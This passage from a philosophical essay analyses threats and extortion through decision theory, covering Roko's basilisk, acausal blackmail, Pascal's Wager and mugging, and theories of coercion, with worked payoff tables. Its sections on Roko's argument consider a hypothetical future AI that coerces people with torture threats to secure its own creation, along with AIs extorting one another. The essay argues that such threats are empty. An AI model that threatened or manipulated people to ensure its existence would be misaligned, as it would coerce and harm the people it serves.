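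A causal Bob might want to rewrite himself as an agent who carries out threats, since that could help him in later dealings. But this would not influence Alice, who read his original program. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same limit from the target's side, in a case they call *retro blackmail*. A researcher obtains an agent's original code, and the agent then has time to rewrite itself before she decides whether to blackmail it. She will base her decision on the original code, so a causal agent sees no point in binding itself to refuse her.

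### What Roko argued

Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky founded. It concerned Yudkowsky's idea that a very powerful AI should aim at *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Such an AI takes the place of Bob, and anyone who knows about the dangers that could end humanity takes the place of Alice. Alice's payment is all of her disposable income, given to reduce those dangers.

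1. The sooner and more surely such an AI comes into existence, the more people it can help.
2. People would give more if they expected it to punish those who had held back.
3. An AI that reasons as the second Bob does might therefore commit itself to punishing them, even though their choices would by then lie in the past.
4. It would aim particularly at people who had thought of this, since they were the ones who could have foreseen the punishment and acted on it.

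The fourth step implies that if the argument were sound, reading it would put you in danger. People therefore call the argument *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Roko offered the argument as an objection to the AI's design. If an AI with these goals would torture people who had failed to donate, he argued, we should not build it. Many accounts instead present the argument as an attempt to frighten people into building the AI or giving money to those who would, a misreading that Rob Bensinger corrected in 2015 in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture would sooner produce a mob with pitchforks than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to give the AI goals that would not let it use punishment as an incentive.

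Bensinger explains that the mistake is to confuse a conditional with an argument for its conclusion. The claim "If someone builds this AI, it will punish you" can lead you to obey the AI or to prevent anyone from building it, but it gives you no reason to do either if you think the claim is false. Bensinger also found that sites that described the argument as a fundraising tool never gave an example of anyone using it that way.

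People still repeat the demand more easily than the objection to it. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeated a summary from a book by Tom Chivers, in which the AI promises not to torture people who work to create it as fast as possible. A reader who saw only that passage could easily mistake it for an appeal to help build the AI.

The forum's moderation also misled outsiders. Yudkowsky berated Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which led them to conclude that he and his readers believed the argument. In 2014 an article in *Slate* described them as "freaked out" by it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant might work and thought it wrong to publish an idea that could only hurt the people who read it. He said he had handled the post foolishly,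 and the ban made the argument famous.

### Why the threat is empty

Yudkowsky set out his objections in a 2014 statement, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon reprints in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. His first objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and cannot change what they did. This is enough for a causal decision theorist, but Yudkowsky rejects causal decision theory, so he needs further reasons.

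One objection is that the AI would do better to bluff. Yudkowsky compares its position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which your best result is that the other player cooperates because she expects you to, and you then defect. A threatener's best result is that people believe in the punishment and comply, and that he then does not bother to punish those who refused.

We can work out from Alice's example when Bob would do more than bluff. Let *m* be the probability that Alice pays if Bob's program means it, and *b* the probability that she pays if it is bluffing. A Bob who would punish her gets 100 with probability *m* and loses 20 with probability 1 − *m*. A Bob who is bluffing gets 100 with probability *b* and never loses anything. Being willing to punish is therefore worth it only if

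100(*m* − *b*) > 20(1 − *m*).

| Alice | *m* | *b* | Bob's average result if he would punish | Bob's average result if he is bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the program perfectly and pays if it means it | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Is frightened, but cannot read the program | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16 | 30 |
| Refuses whatever the program would do | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

Bob's reason to punish Alice depends on the gap between *m* and *b*, that is, on how much her choice is affected by what he would really do. If she can't tell whether he means his threat, the gap is zero, and he has no reason to punish her however frightened she is.

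This is why an acausal threat requires so much knowledge. The man at the door has to study the householder, but she can learn of his threat by opening the door. Alice has to work out Bob's threat herself, using a model of him good enough to show whether he would carry it out, and Bob has to know that her model is that good. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to be. Raemon makes the same point about people who picture a future AI and worry about what it wants, because they imagine it only vaguely and would need a much more detailed model to strike a specific bargain with it.

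One agent could learn what another will do without simulating it completely. Andrew Critch, whom *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes, argues that distant civilisations could reach agreements more efficiently by writing short proofs about each other. But a proof about what Bob will do has to start from an exact description of how he decides. We gave Alice that description in the example, but nobody has one for an AI that does not yet exist.

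If Alice refuses on principle, as in the last row of the table, Bob only loses by punishing her, so he has no reason to threaten her if he takes her policy into account. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same point about an artificial agent that publicly changes its own preferences so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it.

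Refusing is also easier for Alice than it was for Fiona, who might already be holding a letter. Without Bob's program, Alice never receives a letter, and she can decline to work out what demand one might have contained.

Acausal threats may still be possible. Two artificial agents might be able to read each other's code, and then *m* could be close to 1 and *b* close to 0. Yudkowsky allows that agents with such knowledge might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. One commenter on Raemon's post accepts that people can't be extorted this way but worries about what will happen once advanced AI exists, because that reassurance will not apply to AIs. Agents that can read each other's code would have to rely on refusing to give in, and they would face the difficulties about who commits first.

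### A dissent from 2026

In April 2026 the LessWrong user Horosphere argued in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* that these replies are inconclusive, and that the forum's readers agree the threat fails but disagree about why. Readers disliked the post, which had a score of −8, but the score doesn't show whether its argument is right.

Horosphere drops Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent. The threat now comes from any superintelligent AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and that expects to exist in more of them if people fear being tortured for not helping. This improves on Roko's version because it doesn't require an AI that tortures people for the good of humanity.

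The post's main reply to the knowledge condition is that almost everything in a superintelligent mind is irrelevant. Alice needs to model only the part that decides whether to punish her, and if that part consists of the short argument she has just read, she has already modelled it. This is partly right, since the two calculations in the calculator example had to share only one step. But Alice would have to know that the short argument really does settle the AI's decision. The AI might go through the same argument and then set it aside for a reason that never occurred to her. Horosphere answers that in that case she would have been wrong to find the argument sound. That is true, but she cannot tell whether she is wrong, which is the problem the knowledge condition raises.

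Horosphere also notes that the idea disturbs many people, some of whom seem likely to act on it, and takes this as a sign that the threat could work. In the table's terms, these people have a high *m* but an equally high *b*. They became frightened by reading forum posts, and would have been just as frightened if no future AI were ever going to punish anyone. An AI that benefited from their fear would therefore not need to punish anyone to get that benefit.

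The post also argues that the AI could punish people in only a few randomly chosen worlds, much as Schelling's threatener commits himself to only a chance of doing harm. This would reduce the 20 that Bob has to spend, but it doesn't help him if *m* equals *b*, since then spending anything is too much.

The dissent is stronger if the gap is tiny but not zero. Suppose that the AI gains a million times as much from Alice's help as it loses by punishing her. If *m* is 0.3, punishing is worthwhile for the AI once *m* exceeds *b* by more than 0.7 in a million. Nobody can rule out that a person's choices depend on the AI's real intentions to that small extent.

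But nobody can show that the dependence runs in the right direction either. When Roko came to believe that a certain kind of AI would torture people, he opposed it. If people could tell which designs would punish them, they might well help those designs less, and then *m* would be smaller than *b*. An AI would need a reason to think that its willingness to torture people had won it more help than it had lost, and Horosphere's post does not give one.

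One commenter on the post suggests a better test, which is to describe a program that tries to maximise its own utility and reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail, and then check each step of its reasoning. For example, if the blackmailer is in another possible world, is the program entitled to believe that world exists and to let it affect the program's actions here? The commenter also asks whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy of someone from the past because the original had imagined that this might happen. Horosphere answers that the passage of time makes no difference to the logic, but has not described a program of the kind requested.

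*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of such threats. It says that explanations rarely satisfy these users, because they then look for a version of the threat that the explanation didn't cover. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise and talking to a friend, and suggests seeing a professional if the worry persists. He knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not anxious about it. The theory also supports his advice, since even if some version of the threat did work, thinking about it in more detail would only help a threatener.

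### Conflicting demands

If Alice decided to obey, she would still have to choose which agent to obey, because one possible AI might punish people who failed to help it while a rival might punish those who did. A commenter called Interstice, whose view Horosphere discusses, thinks there are too many possible AIs for anyone to make an informed decision to comply with one of them. This argument resembles the many gods objection to Pascal's Wager.

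Let *p*₁ be the probability that an AI will exist that punishes Alice with a loss of 1,000 if she doesn't help it, and *p*₂ the probability that a rival will exist that punishes her with the same loss if she does. She also loses 100 by helping. Her expected loss is 100 + 1,000*p*₂ if she helps and 1,000*p*₁ if she doesn't, so helping is better only if *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂ by more than 0.1. If both punishments are 1,000,000, a difference of just over 0.0001 is enough. As with Pascal's mugger, the larger the threatened harm, the more closely the two probabilities have to match for the threats to cancel out.

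Horosphere doubts that the opposing threats balance, because a superintelligent AI will probably exist on this planet one day and will probably want to have been created. A demand for help in creating it therefore seems more likely than the opposite demand. But every possible AI could make that demand for itself, and helping to create one makes its rivals less likely to exist. Horosphere replies that agents who can compete acausally should also be able to cooperate, and might settle on a common demand. Perhaps they could, but Alice would then have to know what terms they had settled on, which seems harder than predicting a single AI.

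An earlier LessWrong thread, *Is acausal extortion possible*, considers a different threatener, an alien who controls a superintelligent AI elsewhere in the multiverse. The alien has the AI create many copies of you and torture them unless you do as he wants. Since the copies have the same experiences as you, you can't be sure you are not one of them. The original poster argues that an alien would be easier to model than a superintelligence, so the knowledge condition might not protect us. Commenters reply that we know nothing about aliens and don't even know whether the other worlds exist.

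The same person objects that conflicting demands make things worse. If one alien will torture you for ordering vanilla ice cream and another for ordering chocolate, you will be tortured whichever you order. A commenter answers that the aliens can't coerce you if you don't know what they want. This seems right, and it shows why rival threateners matter more than rival gods do. A god who punishes unbelievers may do so even if the punishment makes no one believe. But the alien who prefers chocolate is supposed to torture people to sell more chocolate. If you order whatever you like because you can't tell which alien to obey, neither alien gains anything by torturing you.

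So conflicting demands reduce *p*₁ and *p*₂, as well as tending to cancel each other. An agent might still enjoy torturing people and do it for any reason or none, but he wouldn't be making a threat, and obeying him would not help.

### How the argument differs from Pascal's Wager

RationalWiki, a website that did much to spread the story of Roko's basilisk, described it as a futurist version of Pascal's Wager. The two arguments differ on most points, but both concern a being who has great power over you, who has sent you no personal message, and whose punishment would be far worse than the burden of obeying.

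| | Pascal's Wager | Roko's argument |
|---|---|---|
| What its author wanted | That readers should live as believers | That nobody should build an AI with these goals |
| Size of the stakes | Infinite | Enormous, but they need not be infinite |
| Where the demand comes from | A religious tradition | The target's own reasoning about the threatener |
| What the target must know | Only that the probability of God is above zero | Whether the threatener would really punish her |
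| Must the punisher expect to gain by punishing? | No | Yes |
| Effect of a policy of refusing | None on the odds | Removes the reason for punishing |
| Effect of thinking about it | None on whether God exists | Supposedly makes you a target |
| Effect of rivals | You have to compare their probabilities | Each also has less reason to punish |

The coin-toss objection doesn't affect Roko's argument or Pascal's mugging as long as the stakes are finite. The problem with Roko's argument is the probabilities it uses, not the arithmetic.

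Roko's argument becomes a wager if someone takes those probabilities as given. Roko addressed readers who thought the chance of punishment was only 1%. Horosphere asks how you would feel if you had put it at 0.1%, carried on as normal, and then found yourself being tortured. A commenter replies that an outcome must be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to outweigh everything else. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether 0.1% is likely enough, and for torture that lasted for millennia it might well be.

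But 0.1% is far too high to be a cautious estimate. Pascal needed only a probability above zero, because in his table God's treatment of unbelievers doesn't depend on whether it changes anyone's mind. A probability of 0.1% for Roko's AI means a one in a thousand chance that some future agent will find it worthwhile to torture you for a choice you made when you couldn't tell whether it would torture you.

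## Telling a threat from a fact about the world

A policy of refusing threats is useful only to someone who can recognise a threat. This is easy when an extortionist says what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. It is harder with Pascal's Wager, which philosophers usually present as a claim about how the universe is. There may be a god, and unbelievers may suffer after death, much as there may be a storm. The forum post *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager* argues that the wager looks like a classic case of extortion. It assumes that a god would follow timeless decision theory and so consider how people are disposed to respond. It therefore recommends responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell.

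This advice doesn't affect Pascal's own table, which includes heaven but not hell. But it would change which religion is the best bet. Jackson and Rogers's fictional agent, Peter, ranked Islam above Mormonism and Hinduism only because its hell, in their example, was worse. If he ignored every hell, the three would tie at 2.3 units a year in the long run, with Christianity at 2.1 and his other options at 2.0. A preacher could no longer persuade him by describing a worse punishment.

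One commenter on the post thinks it is more reasonable to treat hell as a fact about the world than to believe that a good God threatens people with torture, and says that modern Christians increasingly see hell that way. If hell is what existence apart from God is like, telling people about it is no more extortion than a weather forecast is. The commenter adds that believers in nearly every revealed religion hold that God is good, so anyone asking whether such a religion is true has to consider a God whose threats are not evil. Others reply that ancient gods often simply threatened people, and that in the Book of Job, God lets a man lose almost everything over a bet.

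Even a good God could make threats. Kiener notes that some philosophers count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion even though it is legitimate. God's goodness would show that a threat was just, but not whether you should have a policy of giving in to it.

Another commenter asks why calling something extortion should be a reason to reject it, since nobody would take one box in Newcomb's problem when the boxes hold prizes but both when they hold penalties. This is a good objection. Fiona, the functional decision theorist, has no special rule about extortion and refuses only when a policy of refusing would deter threateners enough. A test for threats is useful to her only if it identifies the cases where refusing would do that.

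### Nozick's account and its baselines

Nozick's 1969 article gives the best-known account of coercion. In a simplified version of the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, one person coerces another into not doing something if:

- he wants to stop her from doing it, and tells her that if she does, he will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive to her than not doing it;
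- she finds this credible;
- she doesn't do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

On this account, God might coerce a man who converts for fear of hell, but not one who hears the same sermon and ignores it. Roko's AI doesn't coerce anyone, because it hasn't told anyone anything. Fiona needs a wider test, since she wants to recognise threats that she won't give in to and threats that nobody has communicated.

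The form of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat. The entry points out that a robber and a drug company could both say "Your money or your life". To tell them apart, you compare the outcome the target likes less with the baseline, which is what would normally happen. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline. If you refuse the robber, he will harm you, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their money. If you refuse a travel agent, you get no holiday, but you are no worse off than usual. Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", would make you better off than normal if you agree and worse off if you refuse. This procedure counts them as threats.

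Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline it is compared with. In an example of Nozick's, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick says that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

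Michael Gorr asks why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But if they always mattered, many ordinary business practices would count as threats. An electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer always uses a moral baseline, so he counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave you worse off than you ought to be. It is coercive if you also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

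Whether these baselines make hell a threat depends on theology. According to the doctrine of original sin, which Pascal accepted, everyone already deserves damnation. Damnation is then what would normally happen, like the daily beating, so God's proposal to spare some people is an offer on the normal baseline. On the moral baseline, it is an offer only if people deserve hell. A believer who thinks they do will therefore see an offer, while an unbeliever who thinks eternal torment is unjust will see a threat.

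Even an offer of heaven could be coercive if unbelievers simply die and God could save them but chooses not to. A government that refused hospital treatment to anyone who wouldn't swear loyalty would be coercing people, although it would only be withholding a benefit. David Zimmerman argues that some offers coerce. He imagines a destitute person on an island whose only prospect is a job that pays just enough to live on. If the employer is also preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because we should compare it with how the person would fare without the employer's interference. A God who made people mortal and left belief as the only escape from death would resemble this employer.

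Kiener explains that Joel Feinberg doesn't even require the person making the offer to have any control over the problem. In Feinberg's example, a millionaire will pay for treatment that would save a woman's child, but only if she has sex with him.

White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, examines the related idea that a threat is wrong when the threatened act is wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if the employee would much rather lose his tyres than his job. White also finds that some threats are wrong even though the threatened act is permissible. Blackmailers often threaten to reveal things they have every right to reveal. And it would be wrong to get someone to go out with you by threatening to destroy the only copy of your own book manuscript, although you are free to destroy it.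 White's explanation is that a threatener makes the target responsible for ensuring that the threatener does what he ought to do anyway.

This is a plausible account of what is wrong with many threats, but it doesn't tell Fiona when to refuse them. Nozick's slave will get his usual beating if he refuses, and his owner would presumably go on beating him even if he knew that the slave would always refuse. So the slave gains nothing from a policy of refusing, even though he faces a threat in the moral sense. Zimmerman's islanders may gain from such a policy. If the employer stops them from building boats only to get cheap workers, and he knows that none of them would ever work for him, he has no reason to go on stopping them.

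### Harm done for its effect on you

Suppose your neighbour plays loud music every night, which is as bad for you as losing 30. When you knock on his door, he offers to turn it down if you pay him 10. He may be a music lover who never meant to disturb you, or a profiteer who bought the speakers so that people would pay him to stop. You have the same choice either way, but only the profiteer seems to be extorting you.

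Neither baseline reliably separates the two men. If the baseline is the normal course of events, the music lover is making an offer, because noise is normal for him. But after a month of nightly noise, it is normal for the profiteer too, so he can turn his threat into an offer by starting the noise early. If the baseline is moral, and playing loud music at midnight is wrong, then both men are making threats.

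Harry Frankfurt also thought the normal baseline was unstable. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a 2026 ethics handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would be left without the proposer's contribution. With the neighbours, the result depends on how much we subtract. Your nights would be quiet if we removed either man entirely, but noisy if we removed only his proposal. To tell the men apart, we have to remove the plan to make money. The music lover would then still play, but the profiteer would have no reason to.

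Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* suggests that the trouble with baselines comes from starting with the target's situation, which is why theorists need them. If a buyer longs for a first edition of *On Liberty*, its owner can ask a very high price, and a theory that looks only at the effect on the buyer needs a baseline to distinguish the owner from a robber.

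Nozick's account also includes a test based on the threatener's motives. *Coercion: Nozick*, a companion handout, describes an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open but has committed himself to closing in order to influence the vote, he is making a threat. If he would prefer to close anyway and says so only to inform the workers, he is giving a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Nozick's view implies that this is still a warning, because the employer chose only the announcement, not the closure, for its effect on the vote.

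This test gives the intuitive answer about the neighbours, and it also helps to classify preaching about hell. A preacher who describes hell to frighten his congregation is warning them if God damns unbelievers as a matter of justice, but passing on a threat if God created hell to make people believe.

People's motives can be hard to identify even when they are honest about them. Suppose a photographer happens to catch an unfaithful couple in the background of a picture and asks them for money to delete it. Another photographer works in places where such couples meet because he hopes to catch them. A third works there with no plan to extort anyone, but photographers who work elsewhere don't earn enough to stay in business, so he is there because couples pay. Similarly, preachers who described hell vividly may have won more converts, and so had more successors, without anyone inventing hell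 for that purpose. If people generally refused to convert out of fear, there might then be fewer such sermons, but this would not affect whether hell exists.

### Being worse off if others expect you to pay

The test closest to Fiona's question is whether you are worse off because others expect you to pay. A commenter on the 2010 LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* says he wants threateners to pick someone else and traders to pick him.

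This test also separates the two neighbours. If the profiteer had known that you would never pay, he wouldn't have bought the speakers. The music lover would have played his music anyway, and you would have lost the chance to buy some quiet for 10.

Whether to treat hell as a threat or as a fact about the world depends on how God would respond to someone who refuses to give in. A God who knows everyone's policy and punishes people only to change their behaviour has no reason to threaten someone who would never give in. But hell, if it is a threat, seems to be a threat to everyone at once. A government still imprisons the few people whom prison fails to deter, because punishing them helps to deter everyone else. If God reasons in the same way, a person who refuses alone gains nothing by it.

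The test also counts some reasonable demands as extortion. Suppose two flatmates want a clean flat about equally, but one has always done all the housework. She tells the other that she will stop unless he does half. He would be better off if she had known from the start that he would never help, because she might then have carried on doing it all. Similarly, a thief who fears that a woman will kick and shout if he grabs her purse would be better off if she believed that he would take it regardless.

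We could add that defending what is already yours isn't extortion. That seems morally right, but it makes the test depend on a moral baseline again. Fiona may prefer to keep the test as it is and accept that refusing can be in someone's interest even when the demand is fair. The lazy flatmate has a selfish reason to be known as stubborn. But the other flatmate also has a reason to be known for meaning what she says, so both sides again want to commit first.

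### What the payoffs leave out

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues that the decision problem itself does not determine a default, meaning an outcome to compare your options with. In blackmail, both of your options seem to be worse than if the other person had left you alone. But by the time you have to choose, you know that he hasn't, so this default is impossible. It is not obvious why you should compare your options with that impossible outcome and not with some other one. Without a default, it would look like a gift if your neighbour didn't blow up your car.

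The two neighbours illustrate the problem.

| | Music lover | Profiteer |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | −10 | −10 |
| You refuse | −30 | −30 |
| He knew in advance that you would never pay | −30 | 0 |

Your actual options, in the first two rows, are the same for both men. Only the last row differs, and it describes something that hasn't happened. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be what it feels like when your mind tells you not to cooperate, for reasons you can't inspect. In that case, the advice not to respond to blackmail relies mostly on intuition.

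Commenters on the post suggest several ways to find the default:

- *Effort.* It takes effort to blow up a car and none to leave it alone. But someone who enjoys blowing up cars can still demand $10,000 not to blow up yours, and he still seems to be an extortionist.
- *Moral expectation.* If a child is drowning and a man will pull him out only for $1,000, this feels like blackmail, although the man is threatening to do nothing. Saving the child is what he should do. But people disagree about what others should do. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.
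- *Indifference to incentives.* You could ask what the man at the pond would do if he thought that you didn't respond to incentives. If he would save the child anyway, his demand is extortion, and if he would walk away, it is trade. Another commenter objects that an agent who responds to no incentives isn't well defined.
- *Commitment.* If you had convincingly committed yourself to refusing, the blackmailer would have left you alone. No commitment of yours could have made the Flying Spaghetti Monster give you $1,000, so that impossibility is irrelevant.

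The last suggestion is the most useful to Fiona, because it concerns what her policy could have changed. The post's defender still asks why we should treat the two impossibilities differently when we know neither happened. Functional decision theorists face the same difficulty when they ask what would have followed if a procedure had produced a different output.

The objection shows that you can't identify a threat from your payoffs alone. In another of White's examples, a private investigator is allowed to refuse to look for your stolen jewels unless you pay him $1,000, but a police detective isn't, although your choice is the same. In practice, though, you usually know more than your payoffs. You know who is a police officer, and you can ask whether your neighbour played loud music before anyone lived next door, or whether he still plays it when you are away. Comparable evidence about God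 is much harder to find.

You may therefore have to act without knowing whether you face a threat. Let *q* be the probability that your neighbour is a profiteer, and suppose profiteers can always tell who would pay. If your policy is to pay, you lose 10 whichever man he is. If you would refuse, you lose nothing when he is a profiteer and 30 when he is a music lover, which averages 30(1 − *q*). Refusing is therefore better only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

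The larger the possible harm, the surer you need to be that refusing threats would protect you from it. Leave aside heaven and rival gods, and suppose that a religious life costs you 10 and that hell is as bad as losing 1,000,000. Let *p* be the probability that you will go to hell if you don't believe, whatever your policy about threats. This might happen because hell is a fact about the world, or because God makes no exceptions for refusers. Refusing is better only if 1,000,000*p* is less than 10, so *p* must be below 1 in 100,000. If hell is infinitely bad, *p* must be zero, so even someone who finds the extortion reading very plausible can't use it to escape the wager if she thinks there is any chance it is wrong.

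### Clear cases and mixed ones

The tests agree about the extortionist at the door and the firm that sells storm protection. They give different results when an injustice has gone on for a long time, when the target has no right to what he stands to lose, or when someone makes a product worse to sell a better one. For example, nineteenth-century railway companies are said to have made third-class benches uncomfortable so that passengers would pay for second class.

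| Case | Would refusing leave you worse off than normal? | Worse off than you ought to be? | Is the harm meant to make you comply? | Are you worse off if others expect you to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm selling storm protection | No | No | No | No |
| Music lover | No | Yes, if the noise is wrong | No | No |
| Profiteer | Not once the noise is routine | Yes, if the noise is wrong | Yes | Yes |
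| Slave owner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flatmate who stops cleaning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third-class benches | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hell, if God made it to win believers | Depends on the doctrine | Depends on what people deserve | Yes | Depends on whether God makes exceptions |
| Hell, if it simply follows from unbelief | No | Depends on whether God should prevent it | No | No |

The last column is the best guide to whether a policy of refusing could help, and the second is closer to what most people mean by extortion. When you can't tell what someone would have done, their intention is a reasonable substitute for the last column, but it gives the wrong answer when they intend to influence you and would do the harm anyway to influence others.

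Some cases are mixed, and a better test wouldn't change that. A commenter on *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager* expects extortion and trade to blend as often as Schelling's threats and promises do. Another gives the example of social networks that people join because their friends have, and then find hard to leave. The network offers newcomers something they want, but the company may have made leaving difficult in order to keep them.

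### Do the two muggings need different answers?

The 2010 post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* uses this distinction to argue that Yudkowsky's mugging disappears if you commit to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, so the policy doesn't apply to him, and the post concludes that his mugging is a problem about what to believe.

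The tests mostly support this classification. The stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* threatens harm to make you pay five dollars. That harm would be wrong and wouldn't normally follow from keeping the money, and you would be better off if people like him knew that you never pay. But Bostrom's mugger will leave Pascal as he found him if Pascal refuses.

A commenter objects that if you pay Bostrom's mugger, anyone can take your money with the same argument. If each $10 buys one chance in a quadrillion of a reward, someone with all the money in the world would still be about 94% likely to run out before winning. But Pascal calculates that each such deal is worth 99 happy days to him, so by his own reckoning he is better off if others expect him to pay. A test of whether he is worse off uses the same expected values that led him to hand over his wallet, so it can't correct them. The post is therefore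 right that a policy of refusing threats doesn't help him.

It is less convincing about Yudkowsky's stranger. An absolute rule against giving in to blackmail lets you keep your five dollars, but it needs a justification that holds whatever the stakes. Fiona's justification fails when the stakes are this high, unless the stranger almost never approaches people who would refuse. To refuse him, she would also need some limit on how much weight she gives to tiny chances or enormous values, or a reason to think that opposite possibilities cancel, as Hiller and Hasan argue in Bostrom's case. None of these answers requires her to decide whether he is making a threat.

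The stranger can also change his wording, as in Yudkowsky's 2013 version, where he offers to save an enormous number of people who will otherwise die. Compared with the normal course of events, this is an offer, so a policy of refusing threats doesn't apply. But if he can save them without losing anything, he is in the same position as the man at the pond, and on the moral baseline he is making a threat. Fiona would want to know whether he would save them even if he expected her to refuse, and he has given her no evidence about that.

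## What the threatener wants: indifference, spite and utilitarian motives

Fiona can't tell whether the stranger would save people who refuse him unless she knows what he wants. The same goes for anyone who says that harm will follow a refusal. In the original example, paying the extortionist costs 100 and the harm costs 1,000. His motives affect both *u*, the probability that he does the harm if you refuse, and *s*, the probability that he does it even if you pay. Your expected loss is 1,000*u* if you refuse and 100 + 1,000*s* if you pay, so once he is at the door, paying is better only if *u* exceeds *s* by more than 0.1.

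### Indifference and spite

An agent who doesn't care what you choose has no reason to treat you differently based on your choice, so *u* equals *s* and paying gains you nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two gods who would treat believers and unbelievers alike. Nicholas Rescher considers a forgiving God who gives both groups an infinite reward, and J. L. Mackie considers a God who has already decided whom to save, whatever they do.

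Suppose that heaven has a large finite value *H*, and that your probability *p* of reaching it is the same whether or not you believe. If your earthly life would be worth *b* as a believer and *n* as an unbeliever, the advantage of believing is

(*pH* + *b*) − (*pH* + *n*) = *b* − *n*.

If believers and non-believers have equal chances of heaven, heaven does not affect the choice, and only the earthly costs and benefits of a religious life remain. The equal chances also cancel if heaven is worth the surreal number ω. Pascal would still recommend belief, since he thought that converts gain even in this life, but the sceptic he addresses, who would miss his pleasures, would not.

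If most of the people Mackie's God has chosen turn out to be believers, an evidential decision theorist might believe because it would be good news about his own fate. The same reasoning led him to pay the researcher who knew about the scandal. A causal decision theorist would compare only *b* and *n*.

Spite can make a threat more credible, but it can also remove the victim's reason to pay. Suppose that Alice, whose button destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to her, would enjoy ruining him as much as gaining $600. Pressing the button then leaves her $100 better off whether or not Bob pays the $1,000 she demands. She needs no commitment to make him believe that she will press it if he refuses, but she has the same reason to press it if he pays. Unless something else restrains her, both *u* and *s* are 1, and Bob should not pay.

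A vengeful agent is more dangerous to defy, because he wants to hurt only those who have wronged him. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes someone who wants to punish serious injustice however much this harms other people. Such a person has a high *u* and a low *s*. In Schelling's terms, he gives warnings, since he truthfully says what he would want to do. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), Lewis doubts that people can love their country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies. If he is right, ordinary loyalty makes many people's threats of retaliation credible without any special commitment.

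### Self-interest

A self-interested Alice who takes no pleasure in ruining Bob has the opposite problem. Once he has refused, she would pay $500 for nothing by carrying out her threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers what happens if Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in all. The threat is then worth making only if she thinks Bob's chance of refusing is below two-sevenths (about 29%), down from two-thirds without his button.

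Bob also needs a motive to carry out his counterthreat, because pressing his button would not bring back his $10,000. The essay suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. A reputation for vengefulness would help Bob here.

Self-interest can also give a threatener a reason to harm people who comply. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) adapts an example from Schelling in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man complies, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his own chance of being caught. So *s* is well above zero even though the robber bears the family no malice.

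### The utilitarian's calculation

A utilitarian aims at the greatest total welfare and counts the target's welfare equally with everyone else's, so she would see no point in Alice's scheme. If a dollar is worth as much to Bob as to Alice, moving $1,000 between them leaves the total unchanged, and carrying out the threat destroys $10,500. A utilitarian has a reason to threaten people only if their compliance would benefit others more than it harms them.

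Suppose that it would. Each person who complies produces 1,000 units of good, after subtracting what compliance costs that person. Punishing someone does 100 units of harm, counting both the suffering and the resources used. Without punishment, 55% of people would comply. If the utilitarian adopts a policy of punishing everyone who refuses, 60% will comply and she will have to punish the other 40%. The policy is worth adopting if

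good from compliance × rise in its probability > harm of punishing × probability of having to punish.

Here the left side is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, and the right side is 100 × 0.4 = 40. The policy gains 10 units per person on average, even though it raises compliance only slightly.

| Target | Would comply without the policy | Would comply with it | Good gained | Harm of punishing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
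| Responds a little to punishment | 55% | 60% | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Cannot tell whether the policy is real | 60% | 60% | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | −100 |

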